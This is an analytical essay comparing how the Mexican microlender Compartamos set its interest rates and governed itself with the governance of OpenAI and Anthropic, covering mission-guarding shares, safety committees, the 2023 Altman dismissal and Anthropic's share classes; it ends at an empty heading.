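It is harder to say whether the lender misled anyone. NextBillion's *Poor people, rich returns* reports Waterfield's accusation that Compartamos deliberately made its prices hard to understand. The Center for Global Development was not convinced. Danel had confirmed that borrowers received a printed schedule of payments, and a poor woman deciding whether she can repay a loan may learn more from a weekly payment in pesos than from an annual percentage rate.

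A borrower can judge from the weekly payment whether she can afford a loan, but not whether another lender is cheaper, particularly if the other loan runs for a different period or requires different savings. Waterfield argued that without comparable prices, lenders do not have to compete on price and can earn high profits from the poor. His slides show prices ranging from 38% to 90% for loans of similar size, which would be surprising if borrowers could easily compare prices.

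### Who owned the surplus

The charity had kept its rate high after the 1995 crisis so that it could grow faster, and nothing else required the rate to stay high. CGAP regarded this as a real choice, because Compartamos had little direct competition and a near-monopoly over its clients.

Other funding was hard to get in the late 1990s, because banks were wary of charities and development lenders had far less money for microlenders than they did a few years later. Compartamos therefore used profits from current borrowers to fund loans to new ones, and its number of borrowers rose from about 27,000 in 1996 to 64,000 in 2000. CGAP accepted that this meant overcharging some poor women to benefit others. It pointed out that any subsidised lender does something similar when it charges enough to cover its costs, since it could have used the subsidy to charge its existing clients less.

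After the company took over the lending in 2000, borrowers still made weekly payments, and most of the profit still went into new loans. But the company now owned those loans, and each dollar of profit it retained added a dollar to the book value of its shares. Based on shareholdings just before the listing, about 32 cents of that dollar belonged to private investors.

By the end of 2006, retained profits had paid for 41% of the company's assets. Commercial lenders and investors had supplied another 41%, and development agencies, donors and social investors the rest. In effect, borrowers had financed as much of the business as commercial lenders and investors had. The banks and bondholders received interest, but the borrowers, as CGAP observed, would never receive any return on their contribution.

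Buyers in the April 2007 offering paid 27 times the company's 2006 earnings, so each extra dollar of annual profit was worth about $27 to the owners. At that price, the company was worth more than $2,400 per borrower, while the average borrower owed $440.

Some of that price was unrelated to what borrowers had paid. International funds wanted Mexican shares, and few were available. Compartamos also had a new banking licence that would let it take deposits, a cheaper source of money than it had used before. CGAP saw no conflict between gains from these two sources and the lender's social aims, but judged that the largest part of the price probably came from the company's record of very high profits.

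ACCION defended the listing by saying that the proceeds came from the financial markets and not from low-income clients. Fund managers did pay for the shares, but they paid so much because they expected Compartamos to keep earning large profits from its borrowers. They were paying the founding investors in advance for interest that poor women had yet to pay.

### Whether growth required such profits

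The founders defended their decisions by pointing to growth. Danel and his co-founder Carlos Labarthe said little in public for more than a year after the listing, then explained their reasoning in *A Letter to Our Peers* (2008). It included the beliefs that "economic value is a consequence of social value" and that microfinance contributes most by expanding the market. They did not claim to have found the right level of profit, and NextBillion's *Mexican microfinance institution Compartamos breaks silence on IPO* (2008) quotes them as saying that the field had not agreed on one. According to the Star Tribune, the company maintained that its mission had not changed and that pursuing profit would bring services to many more poor people far sooner than charity could.

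According to CGAP, Compartamos's number of borrowers grew by an average of 24% a year between 1996 and 2000 and by 46% a year between 2000 and 2006. If growth had stayed at 24%, the company would have had about 233,000 borrowers at the end of 2006 instead of 616,000. If the loans helped, which is a separate question, those 383,000 additional women are the best argument for what the company did.

The company's faster growth supports the conversion more than it supports the high rate. The charity had also charged very high rates and kept all of its profit, but it grew at only 24%. The most obvious change after 2000 was that the company could borrow. It issued about $70 million in bonds from 2002 onwards and raised about $65 million from Mexican banks and other commercial lenders. High profits made that borrowing easier, since lenders want to see capital behind their loans, but profits alone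 had not produced such growth at the charity.

Compartamos and its shareholders made a stronger claim, that the company could not have grown so fast any other way. CGAP did not believe this. It thought fast growth was good for poor clients and objected only to how the company had financed it. After 2000, public development institutions and socially motivated funds had more money than they could place with good microlenders, and CGAP was almost certain that Compartamos had turned some of them away. The company also had only $1.35 of debt for each dollar of capital in 2006, so it could probably have borrowed more without harming its credit rating. Even if its own borrowing had become a few percentage points more expensive, CGAP asked, would a company with a strong social motive not have accepted that to charge its clients less?

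With lower profits, Compartamos could not have financed the same growth by borrowing alone. If it had earned 15% a year on its capital from the end of 2000 and kept all of it, its original $6 million would have grown to about $14 million by the end of 2006, instead of $126 million. To hold the same assets, roughly $300 million, it would have needed about $20 of debt for every dollar of capital, and no prudent lender would have supplied that. Even with $4 of debt per dollar of capital, it would have had to sell about $45 million of new shares, and the buyers would have owned around three-quarters of the company if they paid book value.

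This calculation is crude, and a more gradual cut in the rate would have required less new money, but it shows what the founding owners would have given up under the alternative. CGAP acknowledged that new social investors would have diluted the owners' stakes and control. It also accepted that Compartamos had another reason to turn such investors down, because it wanted Mexican financiers to see lending to the poor as real banking. CGAP had no access to the company's internal discussions and did not accuse it of simply maximising profit, but said it could not clearly distinguish the company's decisions from those that profit-maximising owners would have made.

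Growth therefore doesn't fully justify the high interest rates. Compartamos could probably have grown about as fast at a lower rate, but its founding shareholders would have had to give up part of the company.

Future borrowers may also have gained less than the defence implies. Ashta and Hudon describe the pricing as favouring shareholders and potential borrowers at the expense of existing ones. They add that a potential borrower has mixed interests, because a high rate may bring a branch to her town sooner, but she has to pay that rate once she takes out a loan. The women who joined in 2004 benefited from the profits made on earlier clients, and then paid for the next round of expansion. None of the proceeds from the listing went into new loans, so they did not benefit later borrowers even in this way.

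An experiment that began weeks after the listing gives some direct evidence on whether a lower interest rate would have slowed the company's growth. Karlan and Zinman worked with Compartamos to divide its branches into 80 regions and randomly assigned each region to one of two groups. From May 2007 the company cut its annual rate, which had been about 100%, by 20 percentage points in one group and 10 in the other. Over the next 29 months, clients in the regions with the larger cut borrowed considerably more. A 1% lower interest rate increased the amount borrowed by about 1.9% on average, and this effect grew from 1.1% in the first year to 2.9% in the third. Lower rates also attracted new borrowers, whatever their income or education.

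Profits in the two groups were about the same. Compartamos lent more in the regions with lower rates, but serving the additional clients cost enough to cancel out any extra income. Credit records showed no sign that it had merely taken business from other lenders. Karlan and Zinman concluded that Compartamos had served more people by cutting rates, at no cost to its shareholders.

These results count against the view that high rates were necessary to reach more women. At least for cuts of this size, Compartamos could have charged a lower rate, served more borrowers and had as much profit to reinvest. But the experiment compared two reduced rates, neither as low as the 61% or 68% that a normal return would have implied, and its estimate of profits was imprecise. Before 2007, the company may also have been short of money to lend, in which case attracting more borrowers would not have helped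 it grow. The results make it likely that the rate was higher than growth required, but they do not show by how much.

### Prices at an AI lab

An outsider would learn less from repeating CGAP's exercise with OpenAI or Anthropic. Compartamos sold essentially one product, so an outsider could divide its price into costs and profit and ask what an owner content with less profit would have charged. The labs sell subscriptions and also charge businesses by usage, and the cost of supplying an answer changes quickly. Once a lab is listed, it has to publish accounts that show whether it makes a profit, but they will not show whether it released a model too early for the sake of profit.

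A price cut would also be less reassuring from an AI lab than from a microlender. When a microlender lowers its rate, its borrowers keep the difference. An AI lab might lower its prices because its technology has improved, or because investors are paying for a race to win customers. Such a race gives the lab a reason to cut back on safety testing, and customers may still be happy with the result. Better signs of drift might be the share of computing power a lab gives to safety research, or how long it tests a model before release, but neither has an accepted standard comparable to the 15% that Mexican banks earned.

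The people harmed may be different too. The women who overpaid Compartamos knew what they paid each week and could decline the next loan. If a lab skimps on safeguards and a criminal uses its model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients are harmed, and they may never have been customers who could stop buying from the lab.

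## Why owners with a social mission did not hold rates down

Just before the listing, Compartamos AC, ACCION and the International Finance Corporation (IFC) held about 68% of the company. All three existed to serve a public purpose, and together they had enough votes to make the company charge less, but they did not. CGAP wanted to know why these owners had not insisted on giving borrowers' interests more weight, and found this more troubling than most other questions about the company's development between 2000 and 2007. It thought the company's own behavior should surprise nobody, since it was a for-profit business.

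### Votes and board seats

The social shareholders held a combined 68%, but Ashta and Hudon point out that none had a majority alone, so decisions would have depended on bargaining, including for the private holders' support. The sums below assume that each share carries one vote and that the private holders vote together.

| Combination | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Compartamos AC and private holders | 71.4% |
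| Compartamos AC and ACCION | 57.3% |
| ACCION and private holders | 50.3% |
| Compartamos AC and IFC | 49.8% |

On these figures IFC's 10.6% could never have changed a result. The charity could outvote the private holders only with ACCION's help, and ACCION could have joined the private holders to outvote the charity. Lower rates therefore needed the agreement of two organisations, the charity and ACCION. (The balance may have been different while the investment fund ProFund still held shares.)

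The board discussed interest rates. In 2007 it had ten full members with alternates, and 55% of them, including the chair, were independent, according to the Mexican bankers' association, the Asociación de Bancos de México. Five people who sat on it around that time can be identified. InSight records that Álvaro Rodríguez, who chaired ACCION's own board, and Lauren Burnhill represented ACCION. MicroCapital lists the chief executive, Carlos Labarthe, and his co-founder Carlos Danel. The fifth was José Ignacio Ávalos, who had founded the charity.

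The investor-data site Zonebourse lists Rodríguez as chairman from 2003 to 2013 on its *Comité Exécutif* page. If that is right, ACCION's representative chaired the lender for the last four years before the listing, and "independent" can only have meant independent of the management. In that case, ACCION was much better placed to influence the lender than an ordinary holder of 18.1%.

Ávalos borrowed $250,000 to invest in the company in 2000, and by December 2007 the investment had grown to $100 million, according to Latin America Bureau's *Compartamos from nonprofit to profit*. He sold a quarter of it and stayed on the board. Ashta and Hudon remark that a charity exists only on paper and is run by real people, and they ask how those people were connected with the private shareholders. It is unclear who decided how Compartamos AC would vote. If they were people who, like Ávalos, held shares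 themselves, then the charity and the private shareholders, who together owned 71.4% of the company, were hardly separate blocs.

The managers also knew the business best, so other board members would have relied on them to estimate how a lower rate would affect costs and growth. Good evidence that a cut need not reduce profits came only from Karlan and Zinman's experiment, which began after the listing, though the social shareholders could have asked for such a trial years earlier. But ignorance cannot explain very much, because the accounts showed a return on equity above 50%, which anyone could see was unusual without the managers' help.

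The managers' shares gave them a reason to defend the high rate. Private investors often give managers shares to make them work harder for profit. Ashta and Hudon object to this at Compartamos because most of the shares belonged to organisations whose professed aim was something other than profit.

Ashta and Hudon also point out that company law commonly protects minority shareholders against a majority that sacrifices the value of their shares, and that the social shareholders may have felt bound by this. But the private investors had bought into a business that openly declared a social purpose. If the founders had written a limit on profits into the company's rules in 2000, nobody could have complained later when the majority enforced it.

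### What a lower rate would have cost the social shareholders

The three social shareholders received about $275 million from the listing and kept shares worth more than twice as much. If profits had been two-thirds lower and the share price had fallen in proportion, as CGAP reckoned it would, the charity's stake before the listing would have been worth about $200 million instead of $590 million. ACCION's would have been worth $90 million instead of $270 million, and IFC's a little over $50 million instead of $160 million. Lower rates would have cost the three shareholders around $680 million in total.

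This money was for good causes, which made it easier to accept. ACCION intended to keep most of its proceeds in reserve, to help cover its running costs, and to back lenders in other countries. Based on the 2005 accounts, each extra dollar of annual profit cost borrowers roughly $1.70 a year, including taxes, but added more than $10 to the value of the charity's shares at the listing price. A director of the charity could therefore sincerely believe that poor Mexicans benefited overall. But the women who paid the interest were not necessarily the ones who would use the charity's health programmes, and the same dollar of profit also added nearly $9 to the value of the private holders' shares.

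IFC had further interests in the company's profits. It had partly guaranteed most of the company's bonds, for a fee of 2.5% of the amount guaranteed. In September 2006 it also announced a seven-year loan of $10 million, the first part of a $50 million package to support growth over three years (IFC 2006). High profits protect a lender against default. The loan, announced seven months before the listing, also gave IFC an opportunity to ask Compartamos to charge lower rates. Ashta and Hudon found no sign that any of the social shareholders used a loan agreement or other pressure to influence what Compartamos charged.

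The prospect of a gain for the social shareholders probably did less to create the policy of high rates than to weaken the case for changing it. The charity had chosen the high rate in the 1990s, when there were no shares to sell. The company paid no dividends until 2004. At the price ACCION expected four months before the listing, its stake would have been worth only about a quarter of the eventual figure.

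### Profit as a demonstration

ACCION in particular had a principled reason to want high profits. It believed that donors would never have enough money to lend to every poor person who wanted a loan, and that commercial investors would supply the money once they saw that such lending was profitable. Rodríguez said that one attraction of the listing was that it would show the world that investing in the poor was profitable. To someone with that view, a 50% return is good publicity, and a rate cut that halved the return would weaken it.

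Donors shared this view. A 2005 CGAP case study quoted by Lewis, "Donors Succeed by Making Themselves Obsolete", presented Compartamos as proof that a lender could serve the poor profitably and stay true to its mission. The company's yield that year was 86%. The people best able to question its prices had worked with it and were proud of its success. Labarthe, the chief executive, spent five years on CGAP's executive committee, and Richard Rosenberg, who wrote CGAP's critical paper in 2007, had long advised the management informally.

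The belief was partly right, since commercial lenders and then fund managers did put money into Compartamos. It is much more doubtful that they needed to see returns above 50%. Mexican banks earned 15% and had plenty of shareholders. InSight itself describes the 2003 listing of Bank Rakyat Indonesia, another lender to small borrowers, whose shares sold for 1.4 times book value. Investors ordered 15 times as many shares as were on offer, slightly more than the 13 times at Compartamos. The comparison is loose because the Indonesian bank had not begun as a microlender, but its listing suggests that a much smaller profit would have made ACCION's point.

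### Owners acting for distant donors

Ashta and Hudon describe the ownership of Compartamos as a chain of principals and agents. A principal entrusts money or a task to an agent, who may have different aims and usually knows more about what is going on. Taxpayers and donors were the first principals. Their money went to public agencies, which passed some of it to the charity and to ACCION. Those two then bought shares in a company that managers ran.

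The purpose narrowed with each organization. The development agencies were meant to raise poor people's standard of living, the charity to do this by helping them get credit, and the company to provide credit in a way that paid for itself. A manager could do the company's job perfectly, as instructed, and still leave borrowers little better off.

The owners also had different purposes. IFC exists to invest in private enterprise, so its aims were closer to those of an ordinary shareholder than ACCION's or the charity's were. Donors lost most of their influence once they had made their grants, and Compartamos no longer needed grants by the time its profits became very large. Borrowers cared most about interest rates, but they had no votes. Their main leverage was to stop borrowing or to refuse together to repay.

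This account explains the donors' conduct better than the shareholders'. U.S. taxpayers could not have known what borrowers in Mexico were paying for their loans, but ACCION's representatives knew, and they could have proposed a lower rate at a board meeting without consulting any taxpayer.

Compartamos could have shortened the chain by making borrowers owners. Credit cooperatives do this, so a member who pays too much interest has a claim on the resulting surplus. Ashta and Hudon suggest that Compartamos could have treated part of each interest payment as a purchase of shares, or turned part of its retained profit into new shares and given them to borrowers. Neither method would have taken cash out of the business, so growth need not have suffered. If the 616,000 borrowers had held a tenth of the company at the listing, they would have had about $240 each, more than half of what the average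 borrower owed. It would have been awkward to decide what was due to women who had already repaid and left, and the existing shareholders would have had to accept smaller stakes.

### The condition missing from the 1996 grant

CGAP's $2 million grant to the charity ran for three years and came with performance targets. The charity had to keep the share of loans in arrears below 10%, increase its number of clients by at least 25% a year, and reach a set return on assets each year. There was no target for interest rates. Ashta and Hudon report that Compartamos met the profitability targets within six months of signing, and they believe the targets strengthened its inclination towards fast growth and profit.

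CGAP acknowledged in 2007 that it had hardly considered that Compartamos might be charging such rates and making such profits ten years later, with private investors taking part. It had assumed that the founders' motives would keep things reasonable, or that competition eventually would. It also admitted that it had urged microlenders for years to charge enough to cover their costs, while saying little about the harm to clients when rates were high because of inefficiency or excessive profit. Lewis thought the trust in competition was based more on faith than facts, and cited CGAP's own finding that rates had stayed high in some countries with competitive markets.

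Even so, CGAP maintained that a condition on future rates or profits would probably have been inappropriate or impractical "for several reasons", which it did not list. One was probably inflation, which had led Compartamos to raise its rate above 100% only a year earlier. A fixed ceiling might have ruined the lender in the next crisis. Another was probably CGAP's general opposition to interest rate ceilings, because it believed lenders respond to them by making fewer small loans.

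A badly designed formula could have done as much damage as a fixed ceiling. Muhammad Yunus, the founder of Bangladesh's Grameen Bank, thought a microlender was behaving like a moneylender if it charged more than its cost of funds plus 15 percentage points. In 2005, that limit would have allowed Compartamos to charge 28.6%, when its costs were more than 53%.

A limit on profit would have avoided both problems, because the permitted interest rate would have risen and fallen with costs. CGAP already measured the charity's return on assets to set a minimum, and could have set a maximum in the same way. Suppose the limit had been a 25% return on equity. A lender that earns 25% on its capital and keeps all the profit can grow by 25% a year without taking on more debt per dollar of capital, which matches the growth CGAP was asking for. Based on the 2005 figures, the yield would have been between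 68% and 74%, depending on how much taxes fell with profits.

Such a limit gives managers less reason to control costs, because they may not keep additional profit. The company would also have needed more outside capital to grow by the 46% it achieved rather than by 25%. The limit would have been difficult to enforce, since the grant was due to end before the new company took over the loans. But Compartamos AC used CGAP's money to buy shares in that company, so CGAP could have made it a condition that the charity would transfer its business only to a company with a profit limit in its rules. The charity still owned everything at that point, so its bargaining position would never be as good again. Private investors might have offered less or walked away, but CGAP would at least have learned how the limit affected their willingness to invest.

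CGAP and ACCION returned to the problem in a later joint paper, with Rozas as lead author, on how development-minded investors preparing to sell their stakes can encourage a lender to behave responsibly afterwards. By the time of a sale, though, attaching a strict condition reduces the price the investor receives.

### ACCION's defence

Elisabeth Rhyne and Guimón made ACCION's case in InSight in June 2007, arguing that Compartamos charged about as much as its competitors and made more profit because it was more efficient. That is a fair answer to the accusation that it charged above-market rates. But it also means that the gains from efficiency went to shareholders, when owners who put borrowers first could have used some of them to lower rates.

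ACCION accepted CGAP's estimate of what Compartamos could have charged if it had earned a normal bank's profit, but doubted that rates could have gone much lower without putting off even socially minded investors. It argued that the company had used the additional profit well, by reinvesting most of it to reach more borrowers. It also said clients cared most about having access to loans at all. They repaid on time, kept coming back and did not mention interest rates as a major problem, though Rhyne and Guimón acknowledged that these clients had few other formal lenders to choose from.

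Rosenberg replied that the argument from growth became weaker as borrowing became easier, and ACCION said his view deserved serious consideration. ACCION's own figures support him. At the time of the listing, Compartamos had a capital ratio of 40%, against an average of 16% for Mexican banks, and it did not need to raise new money. At the average ratio, three-fifths of its capital would have been surplus. A new bank has good reasons to hold extra capital, and Compartamos planned to use its capital to support growth funded by deposits. Still, with this much capital, it could have afforded to lower its prices before 2007.

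Rhyne and Guimón also argued that clients and shareholders mostly wanted the same things, such as a reliable bank with good service and more customers. They conceded that interest rates were probably the main exception. That exception was large because the rate determined how much of the benefit from each loan the borrower kept.

It is not known whether ACCION ever pressed for a lower rate. InSight says in a footnote that the board had discussed interest rates and growth many times, that ACCION had given its opinion like the other shareholders on the board, and that it would not comment publicly on what anyone had said. ACCION may have argued for a cut and lost. But it would have needed only the charity's support to win, and in public it endorsed the strategy. No record of those discussions is available, but the most likely explanation is that ACCION and the charity believed in fast, profitable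 growth, and that their shares gave them little reason to reconsider once the company could afford to charge less.

When an organisation that guards a mission also owns valuable shares, the shares give it votes and money for its work, but they lose value whenever serving the mission lowers profits. Special voting shares remove this conflict by separating the votes from the money. The OpenAI Foundation has both votes and a financial stake, because it appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company and owns shares that are worth more when the company makes more money. Unlike Compartamos AC, it could put the mission first without another shareholder's support, so it could not blame a divided majority if it failed to do so.

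## Who can overrule investors at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have each created special shares that carry the right to choose the board, while investors hold ordinary shares that entitle them to profits. At Compartamos, one kind of share carried both rights.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, found only three companies that have taken investors' money and then let people whom the investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for a cause: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They call the people with this power "guardians". A foundation also controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, but it pays for medical research out of the company's profits, so it wants much the same as other shareholders do. Compartamos AC was in a similar position, because its health programmes depended on the lender doing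 well.

### OpenAI's controlling share

The OpenAI Foundation owns one Class N share in the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. As long as it keeps that share, it has a majority of the votes in any election of directors, so it chooses the whole board. Aguilar and Bracy point out that this power does not depend on the Foundation's 26% economic stake. The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board.

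The Foundation can also dismiss directors. Other shareholders can do so only if the holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation agree, and they may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When these terms took effect in October 2025, Microsoft owned 27% of the company, and other investors and staff owned 47%. Two-thirds of that combined 74% is a little over 49%, so if each share carries one vote, the other investors and staff could not have removed anyone without Microsoft. The board had seven members, so even with Microsoft they could have removed at most two in twelve months.

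If shareholders removed directors, the Foundation would choose the replacements, so Fried and Reiter think the shareholders' power matters little. Not For Private Gain takes it more seriously, because shareholders could use it against directors they consider too attached to the mission. They could not appoint their own candidates, but a director who knows that Microsoft and a few large funds can remove her may hesitate to oppose them.

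The Foundation must also consent to certain mergers and large asset sales, and to any change to the public benefit in the company's charter. Its consent to charter changes matters because a company can easily leave the public benefit form. In Delaware, where both labs are incorporated, the board has to propose the change and a simple majority of shareholders' votes can approve it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024, but the public didn't learn of this until CNBC reported it from state records in August 2025. xAI didn't need the agreement of any foundation or trust. The legal form seems to last only as long as the people with the votes want it to. OpenAI would need the Foundation's agreement to give it up, while at Anthropic the proposal would have to come from the board, most of which is elected by the Long-Term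 Benefit Trust.

### What the safety committee may halt

Delaware law does not set how much weight the directors of a public benefit corporation must give to profit, to the people the company affects and to its public benefit. Fried and Reiter note that a board could legally give profit a weight of 20% and the other two 40% each.

OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security. When deciding these matters, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The charter protects directors from liability for following this rule.

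The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto the company's decisions on safety and security. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation is also entitled to the information it needs for its mission, including access to the company's research, models and employees. OpenAI accepted these terms in its negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

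The Foundation's control is still narrower than it used to be. Before the restructuring, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) once it existed, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. That left open the possibility that OpenAI would never sell such a system. Now the Foundation can object on safety grounds or replace the board, but it has no separate right to decide what happens to the technology. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the rule putting the mission first because it does not explicitly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests may conflict with the public's.

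Aguilar and Bracy complain that the company's charter never defines a safety and security decision. The attorneys general's terms partly fill this gap by counting everything the committee does or decides as one, and OpenAI apparently set out the committee's earlier powers in an unpublished document from September 2024. Fried and Reiter expect safety questions to arise in many AI projects, so the vague wording could let a cautious committee intervene in a wide range of decisions. But a committee reluctant to intervene could use the same wording to decide that a matter was purely commercial.

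So it matters who sits on the committee and the two boards. In October 2025, all seven of the company's directors were also directors of the Foundation. The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board, and at first only one person met that condition. According to Not For Private Gain, as few as two people might meet it a year later.

OpenAI says shared directors keep the mission and commercial success moving together and avoid fragmented governance. This has some merit, since a separate board might know too little about the models to judge them. But the same person has to help plan a release as a director of the company and then decide, as a director of the Foundation, whether to stop it. The attorneys general require annual training on these separate duties. Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious directors probably couldn't keep them apart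 consistently, and that the power to hire and fire would mean almost nothing if the directors' main loyalty were to the company.

Most of the company's directors must also be independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. But the board decides who meets this standard, and some of the directors OpenAI counts as independent have dealings with the company through other organisations. José Ignácio Ávalos had a greater conflict of interest, because he founded the Compartamos charity and also owned shares in the lender.

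### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had more control than it has now. Its directors ran the for-profit business directly, and they appear to have had no duty except to the mission. OpenAI had told investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board consisted of Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. At noon Altman joined a video call with the other directors except Brockman and learned that he was losing his job and his board seat. Brockman resigned in protest.

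The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter collected press reports that give further reasons. Some directors worried that Altman was selling products too quickly, and the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

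Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's business but had only a few minutes' notice before the board fired Sam Altman. It publicly promised to work with the new management but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did the investment firm Thrive Capital. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

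On 19 November the board named Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues to lead a new research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The signers included Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive.

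The board gave in on 22 November. Altman returned, every director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. GZERO Media's *OpenAI’s nonprofit days are behind it* describes the new board as friendlier to Altman.

Neither the investors nor the staff had a vote, but they won because the company was worth very little without its staff, and Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. Compartamos was much less vulnerable to this kind of threat. If all its loan officers had resigned, their replacements would have struggled, but the borrowers would still have owed the company money.

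*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, describes employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the social mission, and suggests that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. The events of November 2023 fit this account, since OpenAI's staff had a financial interest in a company that the board seemed ready to destroy. But the employees could have had other motives for their letter. Many may have trusted Altman more than they trusted the directors, who had given them little reason to accept his dismissal.

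Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson. These guardians acted boldly and, by their own standards, seem to have made things worse, whereas critics usually fear that guardians will do too little. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Fried as saying that the guardians had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". Altman stayed, most of the directors who had worried about him lost their seats, and Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies.

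It is hard to be sure that OpenAI became less safe as a result. Fried and Reiter admit that the directors may have had other motives, perhaps including dislike of Altman, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if he had gone. The evidence about control is much clearer, because the directors had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but could not make the dismissal last a week.

The 2025 terms do not stop staff from leaving or investors from withholding money. Fried told Gioino that the present directors are not really more constrained than their predecessors. He and Reiter still think another such confrontation is unlikely soon. OpenAI presumably chose its new directors because it expected them to behave differently. Rivals have caught up, so holding back OpenAI alone would achieve less. The directors also decide how the Foundation spends its money, which gives them a reason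 to want the company to prosper.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, divides its ordinary stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
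| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |

OpenAI's Class N share gives the Foundation control, while Anthropic's Class N shares, despite the same name, give their holders money and almost no votes.

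The trust's single Class T share decides who fills most of the board seats. The founders' single Class F share normally decides who fills the rest, and the outcome of any other shareholder vote. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the two shares' powers together, because they apply to different votes.

The founders' 50.1% of the votes far exceeds their share of the profits. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders together therefore own about a tenth of the company. They have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave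 them with about 2% of the profits and the same 50.1% of the votes. Selling new shares to the public does not reduce their share of the votes.

Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic gives a less common reason for founder control in its filing, which describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026).

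The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, which is 50.1% of the general votes, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot reach a majority, the 50.1% follows the split of the Class A votes, and public shareholders could then decide the result. The 50.1% lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With exactly three left, two people could still control more than half of the general votes.

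The trust's share of board seats has no expiry date. In 2023 Anthropic gave the trust the right to elect one of five directors, and more as time passed and the company raised money. By 2026 the trust could fill four of the seven seats. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, in consultation with the company. Their main powers are to select and remove directors and to give advice, and they have no authority over strategy or daily management. The company must also notify them before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

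The trust has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but a vacancy left it without one for about five months in 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's appointees, resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break ties, so the trust's appointees could not have outvoted the others.

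It was unclear from outside which directors the trust had chosen. In May, Fried and Reiter listed the company's president, Daniela Amodei, among the trust's four appointees and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, among the directors elected by shareholders. In October, loops listed Liddell as a trust appointee and Amodei as elected by shareholders. loops had worked out Liddell's seat by elimination, because Anthropic did not specify it when announcing his appointment.

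### Who can override the trust

When Anthropic set up the trust, it also gave stockholders a way to overrule the trustees. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by the trust's legal advisers, the trustees and stockholders can amend the arrangement together, but a large enough majority of stockholders can also amend it without the trustees. The advisers called this a failsafe for stockholders. The required majority would grow over time, because more powerful technology would call for a firmer commitment.

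Fried and Reiter call investors' power to override Anthropic's trust a "kill switch" and regard it as the most important difference between the two labs, since OpenAI's investors have no similar power. When they wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not disclosed how large a majority was needed to use it, and the company's certificate of incorporation didn't specify one. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an early reading of that document, found that the Class T stock would exist forever unless the trust agreed to convert it, and loops found the same in the September 2026 version. The power to override the trust therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which was not public.

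The Class F share, which Anthropic planned to issue just before its listing, changes who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders can do so if the employees join them. The employees would presumably vote through their Class E shares, which Popular AI describes as covering specified protections. Public shareholders cannot overrule the trust on their own. If the Class F share counts for its full 50.1% in such a vote, they could not reach half of the votes, let alone a larger majority.

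Fried had defended the kill switch to Gioino, saying that guardians who know angry investors can remove them will push the company in a certain direction but not too far. His argument made sense when the investors held the switch. With the Class F share, the founders can protect the trust from investors who want to abolish it, but the trustees have to worry about the founders instead. Anthropic created the trust to help ensure that the company balances profit and public benefit responsibly. The Class F share would not lapse until five of the company's seven founders had left.

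### If a board delays a profitable model

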